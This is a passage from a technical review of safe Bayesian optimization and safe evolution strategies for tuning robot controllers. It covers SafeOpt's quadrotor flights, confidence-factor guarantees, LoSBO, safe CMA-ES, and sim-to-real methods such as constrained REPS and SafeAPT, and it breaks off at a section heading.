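Noise pushed CMA-ES towards the floor of the hole. It makes SafeOpt more cautious, but only if the model has the right noise level. If the true noise is 2 and the model's noise level is set to 1, SafeOpt still computes a bound of 4, but the seed's true value has a 16% chance of exceeding it instead of 2.3%.

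### The quadrotor flights

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 and tracked its position with overhead cameras. In the 2015 experiment they tuned two gains, which set how strongly the drone reacted to position errors and to speed. In each flight the drone had to move 1 m sideways, and they scored five seconds of its motion on tracking error, speed, tilt and control effort.

The grid had 10,000 combinations, including some that would certainly have crashed the drone. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started with one of these, because the model was most uncertain there. SafeOpt started from a stable but sluggish controller. Its early tests stayed close to that starting point, later ones spread out to widen the safe set, and the last ones refined the best settings. The tuning used 30 flights, with two and a half minutes of scored motion in total, compared with about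 60,000 rollouts for the simulated arm.

The only safety limit in this experiment was that performance could not fall far below the initial controller's. An unstable drone usually performs very badly, so this limit also excludes most unstable controllers. (The initial controller would violate the limit as given in the published formula, but the text describes a limit slightly below that controller's performance.)

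The same idea failed in the 2016 paper, with a different controller and score. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a time constant, which sets how quickly the drone tries to correct an error, and a damping ratio, which restrains oscillation. They scored only the tracking error. Aggressive settings scored well, so SafeOpt classified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe, although the seed's was 0.9. Such settings amplify sensor noise, a danger that the score did not measure, and the experiment ended with a serious crash.

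They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second, or about 29 degrees per second, on the drone's peak rotation rate. With this limit, the search stopped before reaching the dangerous region and improved tracking partly by increasing damping. The margin was narrow, because the drone could hardly make the 1 m move with a peak rate below 0.4 radians per second.

The noise setting made this margin hard to use. The model used noise of 0.1 radians per second and a prior standard deviation of 0.25. If every flight at the seed peaked at 0.4, the pessimistic bound would be 0.60 after one flight and would take five flights to fall below the limit.

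In another experiment, the drone flew around a circle of radius 1 m at 1 m/s. The limits were a root-mean-square tracking error of 0.2 m and the same maximum rate of rotation as before. Berkenkamp and colleagues then added speed to the model as an external condition, so that flights at one speed helped predict safety at another. They repeatedly chose the highest speed for which the model predicted a safe setting, and reached 1.8 m/s before the tracking limit prevented any further increase. All the tested settings stayed within both limits.

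The 2016 paper doesn't say how many flights were made with the second controller. The first experiment had 30 flights. Even if these were independent and equally risky, the absence of violations alone would show only, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is at most 9.5%, so any stronger claim about safety has to rest on the theory.

### What the theorem guarantees

For a chosen failure probability $\delta$, Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that

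$$P\left(g_i(x_n)\le h_i\ \text{for every test }n\text{ and every limit }i\right)\ge 1-\delta .$$

With $\delta=0.01$, at most one whole run in a hundred should include any unsafe setting, however many tests it contains. The same theorem says that after enough tests the search finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. The safety part rests on these assumptions:

- Every safe seed really is safe.
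- The fitness and safety functions are smooth enough for the kernel. Formally, their norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is at most a known number $B$. The norm is large for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel suggests.
- The measurement noise averages zero, and large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian of known width.
- The confidence factor $\beta$ is large enough for $B$, the noise, $\delta$ and the information that the tests can provide.
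- If the method uses a Lipschitz constant, that constant is correct.

Berkenkamp and colleagues found the Lipschitz constant hard to specify, so for the quadrotor experiments they dropped it and took the safe set directly from the Gaussian process. A setting counted as safe if its own pessimistic bound was within the limit. They proved that this version keeps the safety guarantee but may not explore everything that is safely reachable.

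They also used $\beta=2$ instead of the value the theorem requires. They say that a constant factor roughly limits the chance of failure in each test, not over the whole run. If the pessimistic bounds of 30 tested settings all lay exactly at the limit, each setting would have a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. If the errors were also independent, the chance of at least one unsafe test would be about 50%. Most tests lie further inside the limit, so the real risk was probably lower, but the theorem does not bound it.

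Even with the right factor, the guarantee covers $g(x)$, the expected safety value of a setting, and not the value in each flight. The difference is harmless if the noise comes only from the sensor, but a gust of wind changes the flight itself. Suppose the limit is 5, the expected value is 4.9 and gusts add a standard deviation of 1. SafeOpt may correctly classify the setting as safe, yet 46% of flights with that setting would exceed the limit. Keeping that rate below 1% would require an expected value of at most 2.67.

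*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) defines safe optimization by this stricter standard, which requires each noisy measurement to stay within the limit. In earlier work reviewed in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), some researchers instead limit the probability of a violation when the noise is Gaussian with a known size.

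### Confidence factors that void the guarantee

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that the shortcut used on the quadrotor is standard practice. Every implementation they knew of used a heuristic confidence factor, typically 2, 3 or 4. Stenger and colleagues found in 2026 that most practical applications still used one.

To see how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each. With $\beta=2$, an average of 3.95% of runs included an unsafe test, but on the worst function 28.62% did.

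Their first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, computes the factor from a recent mathematical bound:

$$\beta=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac1\delta\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K\right)\right)},$$

where $R$ describes the size of the noise and $\lambda$ is the noise variance in the Gaussian process. The factor is always larger than $B$, so for these functions it exceeds 10, more than five times the usual value. In the earlier example, a factor of 10 would raise the seed's pessimistic bound from 4 to 8, and the search could not leave the seed. With a noise of 1 in each measurement, it would take at least 100 tests of the seed, instead of four, to bring the bound back to 4.

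The second remedy, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), no longer uses the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. The table compares the methods. Performance is how far the search got from the safety threshold toward the best possible value, as a share of the gap between them.

| Method | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that could not start | Final performance |
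|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with $\beta=2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Computed factor, $B=2.5$ (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Computed factor, $B=10$ (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Computed factor, $B=20$ (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The computed factor prevents violations only if $B$ is high enough, but a cautious guess at $B$ stops most runs from starting. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive $B$ from what an engineer normally knows about a robot.

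A poorly chosen length scale for the kernel can also lead to safety violations. When they made it four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt had violations in 12.57% of runs, even with the correct norm. (They report 9.43% for the worst function, which cannot be lower than the average, so one of the figures must be wrong.) Stenger and colleagues cite an earlier application in which a poorly chosen Gaussian process led to safety violations. Berkenkamp and colleagues had guarded against this by choosing short length scales before the flights and not adjusting them to the data.

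### Safety from a slope and a noise bound

LoSBO needs only a safe seed, a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a bound $E$ on the size of the measurement error. After measuring a safety value $y$ at setting $x$, it adds every setting $x'$ for which

$$y+E+L\lVert x-x'\rVert\le h .$$

With a threshold of 5, a measurement of 3, an error bound $E$ of 1 and a Lipschitz constant $L$ of 4, the permitted distance is again 0.25. If the bounds are correct, every tested setting has a safe expected value with certainty, not just with high probability, because the measurement can be too low by at most $E$ and the function can rise by at most $L$ times the distance.

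The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to test next, but a bad model can now only slow the search. An engineer can therefore adjust $\beta$ during learning without affecting safety. Repeated measurements still help, although LoSBO doesn't average them, because a single low reading is enough to extend the safe set. The true value can't be more than $E$ above that reading.

A setting near the limit can still produce a measurement over it, which might trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling $E$ to avoid such false alarms, and did so in their experiments. If the noise is a real disturbance such as wind, doubling $E$ also keeps the actual values within the limit.

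LoSBO's perfect record depends on information that a robot's owner rarely has. Fiedler and colleagues calculated each Lipschitz constant from the known test function and added 10%. Estimating the constant from tests on a robot is risky because those tests must be safe before the constant is known. Stenger and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. The noise bound is also a strong assumption, since Gaussian noise has no maximum. There is no proof that LoSBO will explore well, although it did in these experiments.

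SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. A grid with 100 values per parameter has 10,000 settings for two parameters and $10^{30}$ for the arm's 15. Fiedler and colleagues therefore proposed another version that uses the same safety rule but searches continuously inside the balls around tested settings.

### Noise that varies and movements that go astray

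Assuming a single noise level is often unrealistic, because an aggressive controller may behave less predictably than a gentle one. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) considers noise that grows with the parameter and produces more extreme errors than Gaussian noise would. Standard bounds can then be too optimistic and lead to safety violations. The paper's method instead derives its bounds from simulated noise scenarios and explores more cautiously where the noise is large. In a test on a Franka robot arm, the reward rose without the safety measurement crossing its threshold.

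SafeOpt also assumes that the robot tests exactly the setting it chose. This is reasonable for controller gains, but not for places in a landscape, since a rover that skids may end up somewhere it never intended to visit. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extend safe exploration to such random movements. In their version for a finite set of states, a new state must meet these conditions before the robot heads for it:

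- Its own safety value is within the limit.
- From there, the robot can return to the initial safe set without passing through an unsafe state.
- The robot can get there from the current safe set without a risk of landing somewhere that fails either of the other conditions.

If a move forward might skid the rover one cell to either side, all three cells where it could end up must be acceptable. Shinde and colleagues use a Gaussian process to model the unknown safety function but assume that the probabilities of each movement are known. For a rover on new ground, how often it will skid may be as hard to know as where the danger is. They tested the method in simulation and on a real robot arm that handled unfamiliar objects.

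### When avoiding every failure traps the search

SafeOpt can reach only settings that it can connect to its seed through other safe settings, so it never finds a better solution if an unsafe region separates that solution from the seed. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a two-parameter test function whose safe region consists of two squares that meet only at a corner. All of SafeOpt's tests were safe, but it never left the square where it started.

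Their own method, EIC², allows some failures and learns from them. A crash often ends a test before the robot can record a useful score, and engineers usually assign an arbitrary penalty instead. EIC² gives a failed test no score and uses a modified Gaussian process to record only that the safety value was above the limit. It also estimates the limit from the data. It then chooses the setting with the highest product of expected improvement and probability of success.

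On the two-parameter function, 79% of its tests were safe, compared with about 70% for methods that used a penalty, and it found better solutions. But the selection rule does not limit the number of failures. A jump with an expected improvement of 5 cm and a 50% chance of success scores 2.5, so it is chosen over one with an expected improvement of 2 cm and a 95% chance, which scores 1.9.

Marco and colleagues used EIC² to teach Solo, a light four-legged robot, to jump. They tuned four gains over 50 jumps. High jumps need large motor currents, and if the total current is too large, the voltage drops, the motors shut down and the robot crash-lands. Ten jumps failed this way. EIC² found the best setting on the 26th jump, close to the region of failures. In ten repeated jumps, this setting raised the body to 0.784 m on average, compared with 0.65 m after manual tuning. Measured from the resting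 height of 0.25 m, that is a 34% improvement.

EIC² also estimated that the motors would shut down at a total current of about 112 amperes, while the best jump used about 104. Marco and colleagues suggest using the estimate in later safety mechanisms. But the method always places its estimate above the highest current of any successful jump, so a limit of 112 amperes would permit currents that no successful jump had reached.

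Ten crash landings were acceptable for Solo, but might not be for a heavier robot or one near people. Marco and colleagues intend EIC² for failures that are undesirable but not catastrophic. Fiedler and colleagues recommend crash-tolerant methods over SafeOpt when a crash only wastes a test.

Other methods let the user choose how much risk to accept. SAFE-BOCP, from *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), needs no assumption about the shape of the safety function, but it permits violations at a non-zero rate that the user chooses. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) replaces the pessimistic bound with an optimistic one, so the search can jump between separate safe regions. The optimistic bound is valid only if the user sets the required probability that each test is safe below 50%. For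 any stricter requirement, the method returns to a pessimistic bound, and a wide unsafe region can again keep the search near its start.

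## Safe CMA-ES: an evolution strategy that avoids unsafe tests

CMA-ES can search far more parameters than SafeOpt, whose grid limits it to a few, but unlike SafeOpt it doesn't check whether a setting is safe before testing it. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024) introduces safe CMA-ES, which adds such a check. It draws samples from a Gaussian as usual, then moves any that look risky closer to a sample that has already proved safe. On mathematical test functions with 5 and 20 parameters, it made far fewer unsafe tests than other versions of CMA-ES, and often none.

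### Violation avoidance and the count of unsafe tests

CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm, a family that already had a safety rule called violation avoidance. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) traces the rule to 2009 work on engine calibration. Before each test, the algorithm finds the previously tested sample nearest to the new candidate. If that sample was unsafe, the algorithm discards the candidate and draws another.

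The rule can't prevent the first violation. At the start, every tested sample is a safe seed, so the one nearest to any candidate is always safe, and every candidate passes no matter how far it is from the seeds.

Kim and colleagues compared violation avoidance with an evolutionary algorithm that ignored safety and with four methods from the SafeOpt family. They used two functions of two parameters, added noise to the measurements and allowed 100 tests per run. They recorded the best value found and the number of unsafe tests. They also considered a safety budget, the number of unsafe tests a run may make before stopping. Their earlier survey, *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), describes studies that ended runs this way.

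The budget of unsafe tests changed which method did best. On a function with four separate peaks, violation avoidance could jump between peaks, and it found better solutions than the SafeOpt family when unsafe tests carried no penalty. With a budget of zero it did extremely poorly, because its first unsafe test came early and ended the run. The best method with that budget was a version of SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant, like the one that tuned the quadrotor. Kim and colleagues concluded that evolutionary algorithms are not safe optimizers in general but could become so with a check before each test.

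### How safe CMA-ES moves a risky sample

Safe CMA-ES adds a limit on distance, which violation avoidance lacks. Each batch goes as follows:

1. Express the recent samples in standard deviations from the mean, using the current search distribution: $z=C^{-1/2}(x-\mu)/\sigma$.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the safety values from the last five batches. Find the steepest slope of its prediction near the mean and use that as the Lipschitz constant $L$.
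3. Draw a ball around each recent safe sample, with radius $r=(h-g)/L$, where $g$ is the sample's safety value and $h$ the threshold. If there are several safety functions, use the smallest radius.
4. Draw new samples. Keep those that fall inside a ball. Move each of the others straight towards the centre of the ball with the nearest edge, and stop at that edge.
5. Run the samples and update the search distribution as in ordinary CMA-ES.

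The rescaling in step 1 matters when safety is more sensitive to some parameters than to others. Uchida and colleagues illustrate this with the safety function $x_1^2+10x_2^2$. In the original units, the steep second direction determines $L$ and makes the balls smaller than necessary in the first. If CMA-ES has learned to search with a tenth of the variance in the second direction, the rescaled function is $z_1^2+z_2^2$, which is equally steep in both. But CMA-ES learns the shape of its search distribution from fitness, so the rescaling helps only if fitness and safety are sensitive to the same parameters.

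SafeOpt widens its safety margin where its model is uncertain, whereas Safe CMA-ES ignores that uncertainty and takes the slope from its model's average prediction. Uchida and colleagues do not prove a limit on the number of unsafe tests, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

### One projection, with and without noise

Suppose the threshold is 5, a sample has a measured safety value of 3 and the Lipschitz constant is 4. The radius of its ball is

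$$r=\frac{5-3}{4}=0.5 .$$

A candidate 0.8 away could have a safety value as high as $3+4\times0.8=6.2$. The method therefore pulls it back to a distance of 0.5, where the value can be at most 5. Every sample it moves ends up on the edge of a ball, with no margin for error.

Uchida and colleagues assume that safety measurements contain no noise. If noise produced the reading of 3 when the true value was 4.5, the correct radius was only 0.125, and the safety value at a distance of 0.5 could reach 6.5. A test there could still stay within the limit, but only if the value rises by no more than 1 per unit of distance in that direction.

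LoSBO, from Fiedler and colleagues, avoids this error because it subtracts the noise bound $E$ first. With $E=1.5$, this gives the correct radius, $(5-3-1.5)/4=0.125$. Step 3 of safe CMA-ES could include the same subtraction if the user knows $E$.

Without it, lucky readings do the most harm. With five parameters, five batches contain 40 samples. If all 40 have a true safety value of 4.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest reading will be about 3.4 on average. That sample gets a ball with a radius of 0.4, three times the correct value, and a large ball is also more likely to have the edge nearest to a new candidate. In the hole task, noise similarly misled ordinary CMA-ES into favouring lucky samples.

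Noise would also distort the slope. The Gaussian process treats every reading as exact, so two samples 0.1 apart whose readings differ by 1 through noise alone suggest a slope of 10, which shrinks the balls. Noise could therefore make the balls too large around a sample that looks safer than it is, or too small everywhere, and the published experiments don't show which would happen more often.

### The first batch and the response to violations

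Before the first batch, the only safety data come from the safe seeds. Safe CMA-ES starts at the seed with the best fitness and reduces the initial spread so that about 90% of samples should fall inside that seed's ball and need no correction. If the user asks for an initial standard deviation $\sigma_0$ and the ball has radius $r$, the method uses

$$\sigma_0\times\min\left(\frac{r}{q},\,1\right),$$

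where $q$ is the distance, in standard deviations, that contains 90% of the samples. It is 3.0 for 5 parameters and 5.3 for 20. With a radius of 0.5, the search would start at 16% of the requested spread with 5 parameters and at 9% with 20.

The method also raises its first slope estimate to at least 100. The effect of this floor depends on the units of the safety function. If a seed is 2 newtons below a force limit, the floor limits the radius to at most 0.02. If the user records the same force in millinewtons, the gap becomes 2,000 and the radius can be as large as 20. Anyone using the method on a robot would need to choose a floor that suits the units.

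After a violation, the method multiplies its slope estimate by $10^{v}$, where $v$ is the share of the batch that broke the limit. If 3 of 12 samples were unsafe, the estimate rises by a factor of 1.8 and the balls shrink to 56% of their size. In this case, with 20 parameters, the correction fades over five clean batches. A separate correction raises the estimate while data are scarce, but with ten seeds it adds only 26%.

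Uchida and colleagues varied these settings and found that the best value for the scarce-data correction depended on the problem. A user can try several values in simulation, but on a robot the value has to be right before the first test.

### Results on mathematical functions

The experiments used four standard functions, each with 5 or 20 parameters ranging from −5 to 5. Each setting had 50 trials, each starting from ten safe seeds. The first two experiments compared safe CMA-ES with ordinary CMA-ES, CMA-ES with a general method for handling constraints, and CMA-ES with violation avoidance.

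The first experiment covered the early phase of a search, with 1,000 tests per trial. A sample counted as unsafe if its score was worse than the median over the whole search space. On the 5-parameter problems, safe CMA-ES found the optimum and ran no unsafe tests in more than 75% of trials. Violation avoidance was hardly safer than ordinary CMA-ES.

This was a favourable test because samples with better scores were always safer, so the search moved away from danger as it improved. For many robots, however, the best performance lies close to a limit.

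On two of the 20-parameter functions, safe CMA-ES made unsafe tests only in the first few batches. Uchida and colleagues attribute these to the Gaussian process having too little data. Ten seeds can't determine a slope in 20 directions. One of the two functions is an ellipsoid that is a thousand times more sensitive to some parameters than to others. Its slopes also run into the millions, so a floor of 100 offers no protection.

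The second, harder experiment covered the whole search, with up to 50,000 tests for problems with 5 parameters and 200,000 for those with 20. A sample was unsafe if its first parameter was above zero. The best solution has a first parameter of exactly zero, so half the samples from a Gaussian centred there would be unsafe. Safe CMA-ES nevertheless had a median of zero unsafe tests on every problem, while the rival methods kept making more. At least half of its trials on each problem therefore had no unsafe tests, but the median doesn't show how often they occurred in the other trials, which would matter to someone with only one robot.

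Avoiding unsafe tests slowed the search. On most functions, safe CMA-ES needed more tests than the other methods, and on one 20-parameter problem it needed almost twice as many. It also started slowly on the simplest function, which Uchida and colleagues attribute to an overestimated slope and an initial spread that was too small. The floor of 100 on the slope estimate accounts for much of this slow start. The true slope in that experiment was 2 per standard deviation. With 5 parameters and a seed 2.5 below the limit, the floor would make the search start with a standard deviation of about 0.016, whereas the true slope would have allowed 0.82.

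A third experiment compared safe CMA-ES with variants of SafeOpt. The grid-based versions slowed so much as parameters were added that Uchida and colleagues left them out of the performance comparison. A version that replaces the grid with a moving swarm of candidates could run, but made little progress on two of the functions. Violation avoidance again ran more unsafe tests than safe CMA-ES, even with adjusted settings.

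### Why collisions are a hard case

A safety function has a Lipschitz constant only if its value changes gradually. Uchida and colleagues leave safety functions with sudden jumps to future work, and collisions often cause such jumps. An arm that stops 1 mm short of a wall exerts no force on it, but an arm that aims 1 mm beyond the wall's surface can exert a large one.

For the arm that has to stop close to a wall, the safety function is peak force, with a limit of 10 newtons. Every rollout that stays clear of the wall has a peak force of exactly zero. After the first batch, the floor of 100 no longer applies, and the Gaussian process, fitted only to zeros, estimates a slope of zero. The balls then have no outer limit, so the method leaves every sample where it is, and nothing in the data indicates danger before the first collision.

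The effect of a collision is also temporary. The slope estimate rises and the balls shrink, but the Gaussian process uses only the last five batches. After five batches without a collision, its data are all zeros again and contain no record of the wall.

Supplying a correct constant by hand would not help much. If the force rises from 0 to 35 newtons within 1 mm, the constant must be at least 35 newtons per millimetre. The radius around a clean sample is then at most $10/35\approx0.29$ mm, even if the sample stopped 30 mm from the wall. With an exploration spread of 12 mm, the method would pull back almost every candidate.

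A better choice is a quantity that changes before contact, such as the remaining gap. If the arm aims 1 mm closer, the gap shrinks by about 1 mm, so the slope is gentle and the method can estimate it from rollouts without contact. But the robot needs a sensor or map to locate the wall, and the gap alone doesn't distinguish a slow approach from a fast one. For a walking robot, lean angle might serve the same purpose, but only up to the angle at which the robot can no longer recover. Beyond that, a small parameter change can decide whether it falls.

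### Spare robots as a safety budget

Uchida and colleagues say that the number of unsafe tests a search may make depends on the application. Medical applications usually permit none. When tuning a robot's controller, an experimenter can keep several robots of the same type in case some break, and the number of robots then limits how many unsafe tests are allowed.

The number of available robots limits how often tests can be unsafe. With five robots and a search of 200,000 tests, the violation rate has to stay below about 1 in 40,000. With a search of 1,000 tests, 1 in 200 is enough. Using fewer tests can therefore save robots as well as time, and a method that needs twice as many tests must have half the violation rate.

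The budget assumes that each violation destroys at most one robot and harms nobody. Spare robots do not reduce the risk to people nearby. The budget also treats the spares as identical, although a threshold that is safe for one gearbox may be too high for a worn one.

### Later work on noise and robots

*Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to problems made up of yes-or-no choices. The distance between two samples is the number of choices on which they differ. The method also ranks every safe sample above every unsafe one. Safe CMA-ES has no such rule, so an unsafe sample with high fitness can pull its mean towards the unsafe region.

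The tests used problems with 10, 25 and 50 choices. When better solutions also tended to be safer, the method made no unsafe tests. When fitness and safety conflicted, it found the best safe solution, while the methods it was compared with reached the cut-off of 100 unsafe tests. One of its rules deliberately relaxes the safety check. If the estimated slope is so steep that the method could not try anything new, it lowers the estimate until it can change one choice in the safest known sample. This allows the search to continue, but the lowered estimate no longer comes from the data. The safety measurements were again noise-free, and the problems were synthetic.

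Work on noisy safety measurements has continued mostly in Bayesian optimization. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the approach behind LoSBO to several safety functions at once. Bayesian optimization has also been used much more on real machines. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used it to tune controllers on hardware, while both papers on safe evolution strategies include only synthetic problems.

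*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) applies an evolution strategy with safety constraints to robot controllers, but the search runs in simulation, where candidates can fail without damaging anything. The constraints apply to the final controller, which a statistical check then tests on more random scenarios. Any scenarios it fails are added to the training set for another round.

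OptunaHub's *SafeCMA Sampler* is a public implementation of safe CMA-ES, last updated in January 2026. The user supplies the safe seeds, their fitness and safety values, and the safety thresholds. But according to the documentation, the first trial always comes from a separate sampler, which picks parameters at random by default. In the documentation's example, half of the search range is unsafe, so the first test would be unsafe about half the time. On a physical robot, the user would have to replace that default before starting.

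## Searching in simulation before testing on the real robot

A search that runs in a simulator can crash the simulated robot thousands of times without damaging anything. If the real robot runs only the final behaviour, rating the safety of the samples tried during the search could lead an engineer to choose a slower search or a worse result for no gain in safety.

Faster simulators have strengthened this argument. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) cuts the training of a humanoid's walking controller to 15 minutes. But it also describes how engineers usually then put the controller on the robot, discover something the simulator got wrong and train again, until the controller is reliable. Each time, the final behaviour from a simulated search becomes a new sample on the real robot.

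If samples often fail in simulation, the mean may also fail on the real robot. In the simplified hole task without noise, the rank-based learner, whose samples often hit the floor, aimed only 2 cm above it, while the learner that maximized expected fitness aimed 12 cm above it. If the real floor is 3 cm higher than the simulated one, the rank-based learner's arm hits it every time, while the other learner's arm still clears it.

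### How well safety carries over

A simulator that predicts a controller's success rate well may still predict its safety violations poorly. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three controllers for a Franka robot arm in four matched settings, with 30 rollouts per combination in simulation and 30 on the real arm. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but 0.09 for violation rates. Some of that disagreement is chance, since an estimate of a 10% violation rate from 30 rollouts has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The same kinds of accident, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, still occurred on the real arm.

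*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports the opposite result for a wheeled robot. The robot's success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% over 500 real trials, but its safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. The laboratory matched the simulated layout, and the controller kept the robot well clear of obstacles. Simulators probably predict distances to obstacles better than contact forces. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that, after transfer to the real world, a robot may still place objects accurately but exceed its force limits.

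### Constrained REPS: a simulator that checks every sample

In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* (2016), Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues taught a tracked rescue robot to climb over a wooden pallet. The robot drives forward at constant speed while a controller with six parameters tilts its front and rear flippers. Fitness is the distance covered in 30 seconds. A rollout is unsafe if the robot tips over, hits something hard or knocks a delicate part such as a sensor.

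Their method, constrained relative entropy policy search (constrained REPS), repeats three steps:

1. Draw about 150 samples and run them in the simulator. Record each one's fitness $R_i$ and its safety $S_i$, which is 1 if the rollout was safe and 0 if not.
2. Give the samples new weights $p_i$ that maximize average fitness. The unsafe samples may have at most a share $\delta$ of the total weight, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distribution must stay below a limit $\varepsilon$.
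3. Fit the next search distribution to the weighted samples.

The weights that solve step 2 are

$$p_i\propto\exp\left(\frac{R_i-\gamma(1-S_i)}{\eta}\right).$$

From each batch, the method calculates $\eta$, which controls how strongly fitness affects the weights, and $\gamma$, the penalty for an unsafe sample, so nobody has to guess the penalty in advance. If half the samples are unsafe and all have equal fitness, a 20% limit on the unsafe share makes each unsafe sample count a quarter as much as a safe one. This reweighting has a divergence of 0.19. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the value in the paper's one-dimensional illustration, one update could raise the safe share only to about 72%.

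After about 2,000 simulated rollouts, Pecka and colleagues ran two batches of ten trials on the real robot. They first checked each sampled controller in the simulator and drew another if it failed. Average fitness was 0.80 in simulation, 0.73 in the first real batch and 0.85 in the second.

The real trials corrected the simulator's fitness estimates but not its safety predictions. The method therefore needs a "cautious" simulator, which may classify safe controllers as unsafe but must never classify an unsafe one as safe. If an important quantity such as friction is uncertain, the simulator has to try several values and use the worst outcome. Pecka and colleagues describe the learning process as safe but do not report how many real trials were unsafe. Even 20 trials without a violation would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate as high as 14%.

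REPS without the safety limit found faster crossings than constrained REPS but soon produced almost no safe samples. Constrained REPS also usually missed its target of 80% safe samples, because a Gaussian fitted the safe region poorly. This did little harm, since the simulator rejected the unsafe samples. If half the samples fail, the simulator has to check about 20 to find ten for the robot. Unsafe samples here add only a little simulation time, provided that the simulator recognizes them.

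The other comparison was with Adaptive Traversability, an earlier controller that needed a large hand-labelled dataset. Over ten rollouts each, the two finished controllers had similar pitch angles, and constrained REPS produced no more dangerous accelerations than Adaptive Traversability.

### A damaged humanoid that relearns to crawl

A simulator of an intact robot can't reliably check behaviours for a damaged one, because a behaviour such as a fast crawl may depend on a joint that has locked. In *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) studied this problem with the iCub, a humanoid that costs about €250,000.

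They extended Intelligent Trial and Error (IT&E), which prepares for damage before it happens. An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites first simulates the intact robot and builds a map of about 1,500 ways to crawl. These differ in how long each limb touches the ground and, in the safety-aware version, in the total contact force. After the damage, the robot tries behaviours from the map. One Gaussian process predicts speed and another predicts safety, both starting from the simulated values and correcting them after each trial. The next behaviour $x$ is the one with the highest

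$$\mathrm{ECI}(x)=\mathrm{EI}(x)\,P\left(c(x)\ge0\right),$$

where EI is the expected improvement in speed and $c$ is the safety margin. With several safety limits, the method multiplies by the probability of meeting each one.

Papaspyros and colleagues simulated the damaged robot too, so their study included no trials on a real robot. They tested four kinds of damage, with 20 runs on each of four maps and 30 trials per run. Ordinary IT&E, which optimizes only speed, had a median of about 29 unsafe trials out of 30. A multi-objective version that balanced speed against contact force had more than 22. The safety-aware version had fewer than ten for three kinds of damage and 14 for the fourth, a locked shoulder with an angled elbow. It also found faster safe crawls than the others, although the difference was not statistically significant for the fourth kind.

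Papaspyros and colleagues call this "only a handful of unsafe trials". Exceeding the force limit may not break anything, but 14 unsafe trials in 30 would be a lot for such an expensive robot. Like EIC², the method used to teach Solo to jump, the selection rule lets a large expected improvement make up for a high risk.

### SafeAPT: many simulated policies, few real trials

In *SafeAPT*, Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) used a cut-off instead of that trade-off and tested the method on a real robot. A Kuka arm had to hit an ice-hockey puck so that it stopped at a target without coming within 10 cm of the table's edge. The friction was unknown, and each shot had 119 parameters.

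MAP-Elites again prepares a collection of behaviours, which Kaushik and colleagues call a repertoire. It divides the table into cells and searches for one shot per cell that leaves the puck there. It simulates every shot with several friction values, then records the puck's average stopping place and its smallest distance from the edge. If two shots end in the same cell, it keeps the one with the larger distance. Because the repertoire covers the whole table, the target can change without a new simulated search.

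On the real arm, one Gaussian process predicts reward and another predicts safety, both starting from the simulated results. Their input is the puck's intended stopping place $x$, so they learn over two dimensions instead of 119. Like SafeOpt on the quadrotor, the method considers only shots whose pessimistic safety prediction is within the limit, here at least 10 cm from the edge. It then picks the one with the greatest expected improvement in reward. The first trial depends entirely on the simulated predictions.

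Kaushik and colleagues ran each method eight times, with 15 real trials per run:

| Method | Best reward before a violation | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.97 ± 0.04 | 0 |
| SafeAPT with safety predictions fixed from simulation | 0.89 ± 0.15 | 4.4 ± 4.4 |
| SafeAPT with a single simulated friction value | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 3.0 ± 1.6 |
| Constrained Bayesian optimization without a repertoire | 0.43 ± 0.35 | 0.72 ± 0.86 |

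SafeAPT had no violations in 120 trials, which implies a violation rate below about 2.5% at 95% confidence if all trials were equally risky. In simulated tests, it had one violation in 300 trials of the hockey task and five in 300 trials with an arm that had to avoid forbidden regions. The optimizer without a repertoire had few violations but made little progress.

### Separate models when a real trial is noisy

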